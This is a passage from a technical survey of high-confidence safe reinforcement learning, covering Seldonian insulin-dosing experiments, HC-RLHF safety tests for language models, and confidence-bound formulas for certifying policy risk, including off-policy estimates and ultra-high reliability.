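CF and CR are personal settings that are hard to get right. If CR is too small, the patient injects too much insulin and often has low blood sugar. In the simulation, a doctor supplies a range for each setting, and each day's treatment uses a random pair from those ranges. The ranges include both near-optimal and dangerous settings. The algorithm may replace these ranges with any of 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area.

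Thomas and colleagues had only 27 candidates, so they tested all of them on all the data and divided δ, which was 5%, equally among the bounds. The current treatment's risk also needed a bound, which brought the total to 28, so each bound had a permitted error rate of 5%/28, or about 0.18%. Among the candidates that passed, the algorithm chose the one with the highest predicted reward. The bounds came from Student's t-test, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

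The standard algorithm, which often made low blood sugar worse, chose the candidate with the highest predicted reward. That reward penalised readings below the target twice as heavily as readings equally far above it. The Seldonian version never increased low blood sugar in 200 trials at each amount of data, from five days to a year. It sometimes found a better treatment with one month of data and always did with about five months. For any one amount of data, zero errors in 200 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, well under 5%.

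A rough model of the patient made the estimates less noisy. Without it, the algorithm made some errors, though still far fewer than allowed.

The guarantee caused little delay. The standard algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe, and the Seldonian algorithm began to release new treatments frequently at about the same point. A doctor using the standard algorithm could not have known that 75 days was enough, because that figure comes from running each treatment many times in the simulator.

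Thomas and colleagues then changed the constraint and ran 32 trials for each alternative. The algorithm needed more data when they measured low blood sugar only by the time spent below a threshold than when the measure also reflected severity. They suggest the threshold gives a sparser signal because most readings count as zero. Scoring each episode as harmful or harmless has the same drawback, especially when harm is rare.

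Another alternative constraint prohibited any increase in high blood sugar, which the original constraint had allowed. The algorithm returned NSF in every trial. This was correct because each of the 27 candidates either broke the constraint or performed worse than the current treatment.

### A relative constraint or an absolute ceiling

The insulin constraint is relative because its ceiling is the risk of the current treatment. The simulated patient's blood sugar was low 1.02% of the time under that treatment. An absolute ceiling of 1% would exclude a treatment that reduced this figure to 1.01%, which a relative constraint would permit. An absolute ceiling of 2% would permit a treatment that nearly doubled the time spent with low blood sugar.

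The choice also affects what NSF means. Keeping the current policy always satisfies a relative constraint, because a policy is never worse than itself. But the current policy may already exceed an absolute ceiling, in which case keeping it is unsafe and treating NSF as acceptable is only a convention.

A relative constraint can require at least as much evidence as an absolute one, because the algorithm has to compare two uncertain quantities. The insulin version released a candidate only if the most pessimistic estimate for the new treatment was better than the most optimistic estimate for the old one, so in practice a candidate had to be clearly safer to pass a test for being "no worse".

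In high-confidence policy improvement, the user can set the performance floor to any number, so the floor is formally absolute. In the experiments, however, the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and the test treated that estimate as exact. A regulator's limit on the yearly risk of death is absolute in a stronger sense, because it does not depend on how dangerous the existing system is.

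### Testing a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the safety test to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, builds on the earlier Safe RLHF, which uses those judgements to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. The language model is the policy, and one prompt with its answer is an episode. The true risk is the average cost score over all the prompts the language model will receive.

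Safe RLHF trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold τ. It has no safety test. HC-RLHF adds one on held-out prompts and makes the training constraint deliberately pessimistic:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K has two terms. One depends on the size of the small batch of answers used in each training step, and the other on the number of prompts reserved for the test. Each has the same form as the margin in a t-test, but Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first by four and the second by two. The model therefore has to stay well below τ during training, which leaves room for the optimizer's curse and for the margin in the final test. K serves the same purpose as predicting the test result in the 2015 search, but it is cruder because the multipliers are settings that worked well in practice.

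The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To measure the error rate, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on 1,000 resampled examples, with δ at 10%. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set.

Zero errors in 30 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% guarantee. The trials also don't show how well the test catches unsafe models, because the pessimistic training never produced one.

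A second experiment tested five increasingly strict thresholds, from 0 to −12. It used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 reserved for the test. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. These results suggest that pessimistic training helps, but with only one run per setting, they don't measure how often it does.

The added caution did not make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers from the two methods on 100 new prompts, again with Llama 3.2-3B:

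| Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. On a separate set of prompts about sensitive subjects such as crime and privacy, HC-RLHF won 28% of comparisons, lost 17%, and tied the rest.

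HC-RLHF had a larger advantage under the learned reward model. When both answers were safe, the HC-RLHF answer scored higher 70% of the time for Llama 3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. These scores are weaker evidence of helpfulness because both methods trained their language models to score well on the same reward model. The safety guarantee likewise covers the scores of a learned cost model, which may not measure actual harm accurately.

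### Building caution into the search

Other methods also try to make the candidate more likely to pass. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the 2015 definition of safety to flexible bus routes. It learns a high-confidence lower bound on performance from real operating data and maximises that bound, whereas the 2015 search maximises predicted performance once the bound looks high enough. Maximising the bound makes a policy more likely to be certified for deployment, but it may miss a policy with higher expected performance and a wider margin of error.

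Multi-objective SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping; Satija and colleagues, 2021) applies a relative constraint to several objectives at once. The new policy follows the existing one wherever there are too few data to justify a change. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025), the method can return a policy that, with statistical guarantees, performs at least as well as the existing one on every objective. If safety is one of the objectives, the new policy then can't improve reward by reducing safety.

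*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) restricts individual actions. The algorithm uses the data set and a list of safe and unsafe states to build a "shield", which removes actions that it can't show to be safe. It then searches for a better policy using only the remaining actions. In their experiments, shielding raised both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. This is plausible because the shield uses knowledge that the episodes don't contain, but somebody has to supply a correct list of unsafe states.

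*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) changes the training data instead. It selects whole safe episodes from the records for the new policy to imitate and uses an exact statistical test at level δ. The usual approach reweights single steps, which requires a range of weights that grows with episode length and breaks up sequences of actions that were safe only in combination. Selecting whole episodes avoids both problems, but only if the records contain enough safe episodes. In the benchmarks, safe episodes made up 9% to 52% of each data set.

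### Testing many candidates on the same data

Dividing δ works best when there are few candidates. Zorzi and colleagues use this approach for robots that have to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Their algorithm tests each candidate policy in a fixed list against an absolute threshold, at δ divided by the number of candidates. It uses part of the data to model how the teammates behave and how the environment responds, which reduces the noise in the risk estimates. Errors in the model don't bias those estimates, because the policies that produced the data are known.

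In a simple coordination game called Chain World, with δ at 15%, the algorithm returned a policy in about 25% of runs with only 20 episodes, and it never returned an unreliable one. A standard algorithm returned an unreliable policy in 10% to 25% of runs. Without the model, the new algorithm rarely returned a policy in Chain World and never returned one in a two-player form of blackjack, even with 10,000 episodes.

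*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) divides the error rate further in a method for clinical decisions. The method tests each policy once for how often its set of possible diagnoses includes the right one, and once per patient group for harmful actions. Ten policies and four groups make 50 tests, so an overall error rate of 5% leaves 0.1% for each. The user can then choose any policy that passes. However, the list of policies must be final before anyone looks at the test results, and adding candidates after a failure would require a new argument for the guarantee.

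When there are many candidate policies, both dividing δ and splitting the data can work badly. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, studied a company that wanted to text the users most likely to respond, in order to improve retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. It had 2,949 candidate policies, so dividing a δ of 10% equally would leave about 0.003% for each. If the data are split instead, and the effects are small compared with the noise, the policy that looks best on one part often fails on the other.

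SNPL avoids both by adding random noise to the selection:

1. It computes bounds for each policy on all the data, adds noise, and keeps the policies that appear to pass, up to a maximum number.
2. Because of the noise, changing any single observation has almost no effect on which policies it keeps. The selection therefore can't fit itself closely to chance patterns in the data.
3. It recomputes the bounds for the remaining policies without noise, using a somewhat smaller error rate to pay for the reuse of the data.
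4. It returns the policy with the best predicted result among those that pass, or else the existing policy.

At the recommended settings, step 3 divides at least about half of the original error rate among a short list of policies instead of 2,949. With strict bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of 300 simulations. The alternatives, which divided δ or split the data, returned one in at most 34%. SNPL made no errors, and its average improvement in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's.

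These results depend on the noisy setting for which Cho and colleagues designed the method. On synthetic data with clearer effects and 2,500 candidates, the method returned a new policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for dividing δ. Splitting the data returned one in 51% of runs when a quarter of the data went to the search, 40% when half did and 21% when three quarters did. This supports the 2015 decision to keep most of the data for the test.

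### What the guarantee costs

The amount of data needed varies enormously between these studies:

| Task | δ | Runs that released a new policy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, strict bound | 5% | None with 50 episodes; improvements with 900 | Below 0.6%, in the incremental version |
| Insulin dosing | 5% | Some with 1 month of data; all with about 5 months | 0 in 200 trials |
| Language model | 10% | All 30, with 1,000 examples | 0 in 30 trials |
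| Text messages, SNPL with strict bounds | 10% | 99.3% with 12,000 observations | None |
| Chain World | 15% | About 25% with 20 episodes | None |
| Level-based foraging | 5% | About 75% with 10,000 episodes | None |

The last row shows another experiment by Zorzi and colleagues, in which two players have to collect food together. It has more than 31,000 combinations of state and action, which makes the effect of a new policy much harder to estimate. The figures in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, the error rates and the distance between the candidates and the threshold differ. A policy whose risk is far below its ceiling can pass with little data, but the amount needed grows as the risk approaches the ceiling and may exceed what anyone could collect.

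The loss of performance was usually small once there were enough data. In the insulin experiment, the Seldonian algorithm improved the expected reward every time it changed the treatment. When predicting student grades, the Seldonian algorithm was slightly less accurate than the standard ones and never returned NSF. In a related experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted whether students would average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian classifiers never exceeded the 5% error rate, but with small data sets they were sometimes much less accurate or often returned no solution.

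When the algorithm returns NSF, a better policy may go unused. Suppose a new insulin treatment would reduce harmful days from 1% to 0.5%, and the algorithm needs five months to confirm this. Each patient would have about 0.75 more harmful days on average because of the delay. Accepting this to avoid a dangerous treatment is reasonable if the harm is mild and the current treatment is tolerable, but much less so if the current policy is already causing serious harm.

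Some of the drawback comes from the algorithm being more cautious than the user requested. If the user permits a 5% error rate and the actual rate is below 0.6%, the algorithm has rejected policies it could have released within the guarantee. In Mountain Car, the incremental algorithm with the bootstrap bound found improvements with as few as 50 episodes, and its error rate stayed below 0.6%.

Approximate bounds are less reliable when the test set is small. Cho and colleagues found that when data splitting used 500 or fewer observations and put a quarter of them in the test set, up to 44% of the new policies it released broke a constraint. The 10% limit set by δ applies to all runs, not just those that released a new policy, so this result does not by itself prove that the method exceeded the limit. But a user who received one of those new policies would have had little reason to trust it.

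## From test data to an upper bound on risk

The safety test needs an upper confidence bound, which adds a margin for error to the estimated risk. For a candidate with true risk C(π), the bound U must satisfy

Pr(U ≥ C(π)) ≥ 1 − δ

Several formulas meet this requirement, exactly or approximately. They make different assumptions about the costs, and the choice of formula can determine whether a policy passes.

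### Formulas and assumptions

Suppose the candidate runs for n independent episodes, under the conditions of real use, and their average cost is X̄.

Hoeffding's inequality covers any costs between 0 and a known maximum b:

U = X̄ + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The formula works for any number of episodes and any pattern of costs within that range. Its margin is wide because it has to allow for costs that vary as much as the range permits. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) is one of many works to point out that the interval stays wide even when the costs hardly vary.

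The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, applies when each episode is either harmful or harmless. If k of the n episodes are harmful, U is the value of p that solves

Pr(k or fewer harms in n episodes, if the true risk is p) = δ

or, written out,

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing from i = 0 to k

If the true risk were higher than U, the probability of a result this good would be below δ. This assumes only that the episodes are independent and that each has the same probability of harm.

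Student's t replaces the worst case with the variation in the sample:

U = X̄ + t × s/√n

Here, s is the sample standard deviation and t is a value from a standard table, about 1.65 for a large test at 95% confidence. The bound is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed. For most data, this becomes nearly true as n grows. Thomas (2015) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* that statisticians often regard 30 observations as enough, but this rule fails badly when harm is rare.

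The bootstrap estimates the variation by resampling. A computer draws n episodes at random from the test data, putting each one back after drawing it, and records their average cost. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the 95% bound is the value that 95% of these averages do not exceed. A refined version, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), also adjusts for lopsided data. No version requires normality, but all rely on the sample resembling the population. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) classes bootstrap bounds as "semi-safe" because they have no guarantee for a finite sample.

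### Applying the bounds to the running example

The running example has four harms in 1,000 test episodes, a 1% ceiling and a δ of 5%. For Hoeffding's inequality, the calculation is

0.004 + √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.004 + 0.039 = 0.043

which gives a bound of 4.3%, far above the ceiling. The other methods give much lower figures:

| Bound | 4 harms in 1,000 | 5 harms in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.3%, fails | 4.4%, fails |
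| Exact binomial | 0.91%, passes | 1.05%, fails |
| Student's t | 0.73%, passes | 0.87%, passes |
| Simple bootstrap | about 0.8%, passes | about 0.9%, passes |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the policy would fail even if it caused no harm during testing, because the 3.9% margin alone exceeds the ceiling. To pass, it would need about 15,000 test episodes if none caused harm, or about 42,000 if its estimated risk stayed at 0.4%.

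The results for five harms show the danger of the approximate methods. A policy with a true risk of exactly 1% causes five or fewer harms in about 7% of tests. A policy just above the ceiling has practically the same chance of passing under Student's t, so the error rate exceeds the permitted 5%. The exact test allows at most four harms, and such a policy stays within that limit in only 2.9% of tests. The exact test's error rate can't be raised to exactly 5% because the number of harms has to be an integer.

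An error rate of 7% instead of 5% may not matter much, but the approximation gets worse with less data. If a test has only 100 episodes and none is harmful, the sample standard deviation is zero, so Student's t gives an upper bound of 0%. The bootstrap gives the same bound, since resampling harmless episodes can never produce a harmful one. The policy would therefore pass for any ceiling, even though a policy with a true risk of 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 episodes without harm. For rare harms that are either present or absent, there is little reason to use these methods, because the exact bound is easy to calculate.

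### The margin that the test imposes

With the user's ceiling of 1%, the exact test passes a policy only if its estimated risk is 0.4% or lower. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% passes about 44% of the time. A designer who wants a 90% chance of passing has to aim for a true risk of about 0.24%, roughly a quarter of the ceiling.

The margin shrinks with more data. With 10,000 test episodes, the exact test allows up to 83 harms, or 0.83%, and a policy with a true risk of 0.5% almost always passes.

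However, the designer must fix the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a designer plans a test of 299 episodes, which a policy passes at a ceiling of 1% only if no harms occur. One harm occurs, so the designer extends the test to 473 episodes, where the exact bound allows one harm. Each test alone has an error rate of at most 5%, but a policy with a true risk of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing at least one of them.

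### Tighter bounds that remain valid

Many costs are graded instead of simply present or absent, so the exact binomial bound does not apply. A common alternative to Hoeffding's inequality is the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil, which uses the sample variance s². For costs between 0 and 1,

U = X̄ + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

The last term allows for error in the variance estimate. It is needed because, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) explains, putting the sample variance into an older formula designed for the true variance does not always give a valid interval. In the running example the bound is 1.8%, which is still too high to pass but less than half of Hoeffding's figure. The improvement is greatest when outcomes vary little, which is why *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task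 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the bound for reliable policies.

Another approach is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each episode that it will be harmless. The odds would be fair if the true risk were exactly 1%. If the true risk is 1% or more, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1%. A gambler who stakes everything multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each harmless episode and has $20.19 after 299 of them. A single harmful episode would wipe out all of it, so practical strategies stake less. Since the 1-in-20 limit covers the entire sequence of bets, the user can watch the results and stop at any time.

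That flexibility is of no use when the number of observations is fixed. *STaR-Bets* (2025) finds that earlier betting strategies do not give the narrowest intervals in this case, and proposes a strategy that recalculates its target as the data come in.

In 2026 a much simpler method gained a proof. Gaffke had proposed a test for averages and conjectured that it was valid. The upper bound that follows from it takes three steps:

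1. Add one imaginary episode with the highest possible cost to the test data.
2. Divide a total weight of 1 at random among the n + 1 episodes, with every possible division equally likely, and calculate the weighted average cost.
3. Set U at the value that this weighted average exceeds with probability δ.

When harms are scored as 0 or 1, Gaffke's bound equals the binomial bound, which is 0.91% in the running example. Gaffke's bound also works for scores between 0 and 1. If each of the four harms were scored 0.5 instead of 1, it would be about 0.56%, compared with 4.1% for Hoeffding's.

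According to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), Vlassis and Thomas have now proved the conjecture in full. The paper also shows that the interval is close to the narrowest possible for large samples. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid bound that ranks possible samples in the same order, from best to worst, can improve on Gaffke's. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides free software for Python and R and recommends the method for costs that take a limited set of values.

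*Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) explains why such improvements are possible. The ideal upper bound is the highest true risk that would still give more than a δ chance of a result as good as the one observed. Calculating it directly means searching over every possible distribution of costs. Hoeffding's inequality replaces this search with a simple but loose approximation, while Phan and Learned-Miller use a computer to do part of it. Their method can produce a valid bound even from Student's t, which is not valid for all costs between 0 and 1, because it uses Student's t only to rank samples. The calculation can be slow, and the resulting bound has no simple formula.

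### How many harmless episodes a ceiling requires

There is a limit to what better formulas can achieve. If a test has n episodes and none is harmful, the exact bound falls to the ceiling d when (1 − d)ⁿ = δ. The required number of episodes is therefore

n = ln δ / ln(1 − d)

At 95% confidence, the number of harmless test episodes needed to release a policy is about three divided by the risk ceiling. No valid method can require fewer, because a policy whose risk equals the ceiling would then have more than a 5% chance of causing no harm in testing.

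| Risk ceiling per episode | Episodes with no harm | Episodes with one harm | Time for one insulin patient with no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 8,200 years |

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional test episodes than lowering the risk ceiling. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of episodes from 299 to 459, while lowering the ceiling by a factor of 100 makes the test 100 times longer.

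Collecting enough test data is manageable for mild and fairly common harms, but it is a serious obstacle for death or catastrophic failure, which need the lowest ceilings. The British limit for members of the public is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. To show that an insulin policy meets this limit, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 patient-years without a death caused by the policy. Testing on patients would also expose them to the risk before anyone had shown it to be tolerable.

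A designer could instead limit a more common warning sign, such as severe low blood sugar. The test would be much shorter, but δ would not cover errors in the assumed link between the warning sign and death.

### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Engineers had this debate about conventional software long before learned policies. In civil aviation, critical equipment had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that software met this requirement.

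They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer who has no prior belief about that rate and has seen the software run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must already have seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. The classical calculation used for the risk ceiling requires three billion failure-free hours to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. The two approaches start from different ideas of probability, but both require at least a million times as much testing as the 1,000 hours observed.

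Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. A strong prior belief can, but it needs its own justification. In their example, the target is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts only 1,000 hours, so the observer essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before the test begins. A good record for the development method adds little. If the method succeeded in all of its last n projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this still leaves an 8% chance of failure.

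Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely use more than ten.

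Faster testing helps only with some systems. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate falls to about 16 months. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves little time. Someone also has to check whether each output is correct, which may take longer than producing it.

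Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs and estimated that finding the last fault necessary to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long run without failure. Retraining a learned policy raises the same difficulty, because a failure-free run by the old version does not test the new one.

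In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that computer simulation can now supply far more test cases. The main doubt is then whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the software that judges the results can recognise a failure. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B needed a failure probability of no more than one in ten million per demand, while the one for the UK EPR, a newer reactor proposed for Britain, needed one in a billion.

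Other writers had attributed to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They rejected this because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that skipping it where it is possible could miss a chance to reduce risk. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

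I think the 1993 arithmetic is sound, and it applies directly to learned policies. An ordinary test can establish a 1% ceiling, but not a one-in-a-billion ceiling unless the episodes take very little time and compute and the simulator is trustworthy.

### Estimating risk from another policy's data

So far the test episodes have come from the candidate itself. A designer who considers the candidate too dangerous to run has only records of an existing policy. Calculating a confidence bound for a new policy from such records is called high-confidence off-policy evaluation. The usual tool is importance sampling, the reweighting technique behind high-confidence policy improvement. It gives each recorded episode a weight:

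w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken / old policy's probability of it)

The estimated risk is the average of weight times cost.

Suppose an insulin policy makes two decisions a day, each between a low and a high dose. The old policy chooses the high dose 20% of the time and the new one 60% of the time, independently at each meal. A day with two high doses has a weight of (0.6/0.2) × (0.6/0.2) = 9. In 10,000 recorded days, the totals might be:

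| Doses | Days | Weight | Harmful days | Weight × harmful days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 400 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| One high, one low | 3,200 | 1.5 | 32 | 48 |
| Both low | 6,400 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 52 | 228 |

The old policy's estimated risk is 52/10,000, or 0.52%. The new policy's is 228/10,000, or 2.28%, which is more than four times as high. We can estimate this from the records even though nobody has run the new policy.

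The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because 20 harmful days account for nearly 80% of it. To match the precision of a direct test of the new policy, the designer needs about 7.6 times as many episodes.

The method also requires the probability that the old policy would take each recorded action. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) lists this requirement among the method's main drawbacks, along with very large weights. A computer can log these probabilities, but a doctor's notes do not normally contain them. If the old policy never took some action, its records contain no information about the harm that action would do.

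### Heavy tails

The weights of individual decisions multiply, so a long episode can have an extreme weight. With 20 decisions instead of two, a day of only high doses would have a weight of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. The old policy would produce such a day about once in 95 trillion days. Most samples contain no such day, but its possibility still widens the margin in Hoeffding's inequality, which is proportional to the largest possible value.

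Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, demonstrated the effect on a shortened version of the Mountain Car task. They measured performance from 0 to 1 and used 100,000 recorded episodes. The weighted performance of a single episode could in principle exceed a billion, but the highest value they observed was about 316. The average was 0.191. They compared four lower bounds on performance at 95% confidence:

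| Method | Lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Their truncated bound | 0.154 |

The first two are useless, since performance can never be below 0. Anderson's bound depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it needs all the data to come from a single policy. The fourth method replaces every value above a threshold c with c and then applies the empirical Bernstein bound:

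L = Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

Here Ȳ and s² are the average and variance after truncation. Truncating high values cannot raise the true average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the original average. The algorithm chooses the threshold c on a separate 5% of the data, because a low threshold discards too much performance and a high one brings back the huge margin. In this example the best threshold was around 100.

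Truncation would make an upper bound on risk unsafe, because it would remove the most heavily weighted harms. Thomas instead recommends reversing the cost before applying the weights. For costs between 0 and 1, the algorithm weights 1 − cost, finds a lower bound L on its average, and sets the upper bound U = 1 − L. This method is also safe for actions that the old policy never took, because their absence from the data lowers the estimated share of harmless episodes and so raises the bound on risk.

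The reversal gives a looser bound when harm is rare, because the margin then depends on the weights of all the harmless episodes. In the two-dose example, it gives an upper bound of about 7.7%, even without truncation. An empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted harms themselves gives 4.2%, because the largest possible weight is only 9. For long episodes, the largest possible weight becomes so large that the Bernstein bound is too loose to be useful, and the reversal is the practical choice.

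Even the truncated bound needs a great deal of data. Thomas and colleagues also applied it to a simulator built from the records of a Fortune 50 company's website, where a new advertising policy increased the expected number of clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086. They needed two million recorded episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was any better. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that many episodes in days or weeks, but a hospital could not.

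### Strict and approximate bounds on skewed data

In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues also measured how often strict and approximate bounds fail. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with a true mean of 100 and a long upper tail, similar to that of weighted performance. For samples of 20 to 2,000 values, they calculated 95% lower bounds in three ways and repeated this 100,000 times:

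- The strict truncated bound was never above the true mean, although 5% of errors would have been acceptable.
- Student's t made fewer than 5% of errors with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew.
- The BCa bootstrap stayed close to 5% throughout. In a longer version of the experiment, with as few as five values, Thomas found that it was slightly above 5%.

These results explain why the approximate methods found improvements so much sooner in Mountain Car. Student's t looks cautious here only because the experiment concerned lower bounds. A small sample from a distribution with a long upper tail usually misses the rare high values, so its average is too low. This is harmless for a lower bound on performance but dangerous for an upper bound on risk. In the running example, which needs an upper bound on risk, the error rate of Student's t was too high.

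Some approximate methods also use a biased estimate. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which greatly reduces the noise. But if there is only one episode, its weight cancels out and the estimate is that episode's cost, which on average equals the old policy's risk. The estimate moves towards the new policy's risk only as data accumulate. In one of Thomas's experiments, where the new policy was worse than the old one, lower bounds of this kind were on average too high.

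Thomas considers this tolerable when the aim is to improve on the old policy, because an estimate biased towards the old policy's performance will rarely make a worse policy look better than the old one. This reasoning does not apply to an absolute ceiling. In the two-dose example, the old policy's risk is 0.52%, below a 1% ceiling, while the new policy's is 2.28%. With little data, the bias could make the new policy appear to comply.

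### Newer methods for off-policy bounds

Recent work aims to control the weights while discarding less information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the truncated bound as a "safety certificate" and reports a newer alternative that shrinks large weights smoothly, on a logarithmic scale. The resulting bounds are valid for both choosing and evaluating a policy. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) applies a betting method to the weighted values. It gets an upper bound by the same reversal as Thomas and proves a limit on the interval's width. But its setting has one decision per episode, so weights do not multiply over many steps. Other betting methods allow continuous monitoring of off-policy data, and *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* notes that some do not require a known limit on the weights.

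Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and simulate the new policy in it. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this alongside importance sampling, direct prediction of future reward, and "doubly robust" methods that combine prediction with weighting. *Bootstrapping with Models* found that resampling with a learned model needed far less data than importance sampling. But if no model of the chosen type can represent the real environment, the estimate stays wrong no matter how much data there is. The doubly robust version avoids this error in large samples, but it has no strict guarantee in small ones.

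*PERRY* (2025) calculates intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) deals with policies that keep learning while in use. Existing off-policy intervals for these policies often contain the true value much less frequently than they should. The paper fits a simulator to the records and widens the interval to allow for the simulator's errors. Its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows, so a user who needs a strict limit on the error rate in a small test still needs a bound that is valid for any sample size.

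## What can be believed about a policy that has passed

A regulator usually has to judge a single policy, and wants to know the probability that its true risk is above the ceiling given that it passed the safety test. This probability can be much higher than δ, because the Seldonian guarantee only limits how often the algorithm would release a policy over the ceiling across many data sets.

The error rate and this probability are easy to confuse. Thomas and colleagues (2015) describe "a policy is safe" as "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data". But forming a belief about one policy from an error rate over repeated data sets requires other information, such as how many of the candidates are safe to begin with.

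### The error rate among released policies

The permitted error rate is a share of all runs, and every refusal counts as a success. For the runs that do release a policy, the definition of conditional probability gives

Pr(over the ceiling | release) = Pr(over the ceiling and release) / Pr(release)

The algorithm keeps the numerator at or below δ, so

Pr(over the ceiling | release) ≤ δ / Pr(release)

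If every run releases a policy, the limit on the share of released policies that are over the ceiling is δ. This was nearly the case in the language-model trials of Chittepu and colleagues, where all 30 candidates passed. In the Chain World game, δ was 15% and the algorithm released a policy in about a quarter of runs, so the limit is 60%. If δ is 5% and only 5% of runs release a policy, the limit is 100%, so every released policy could be over the ceiling without violating the guarantee.

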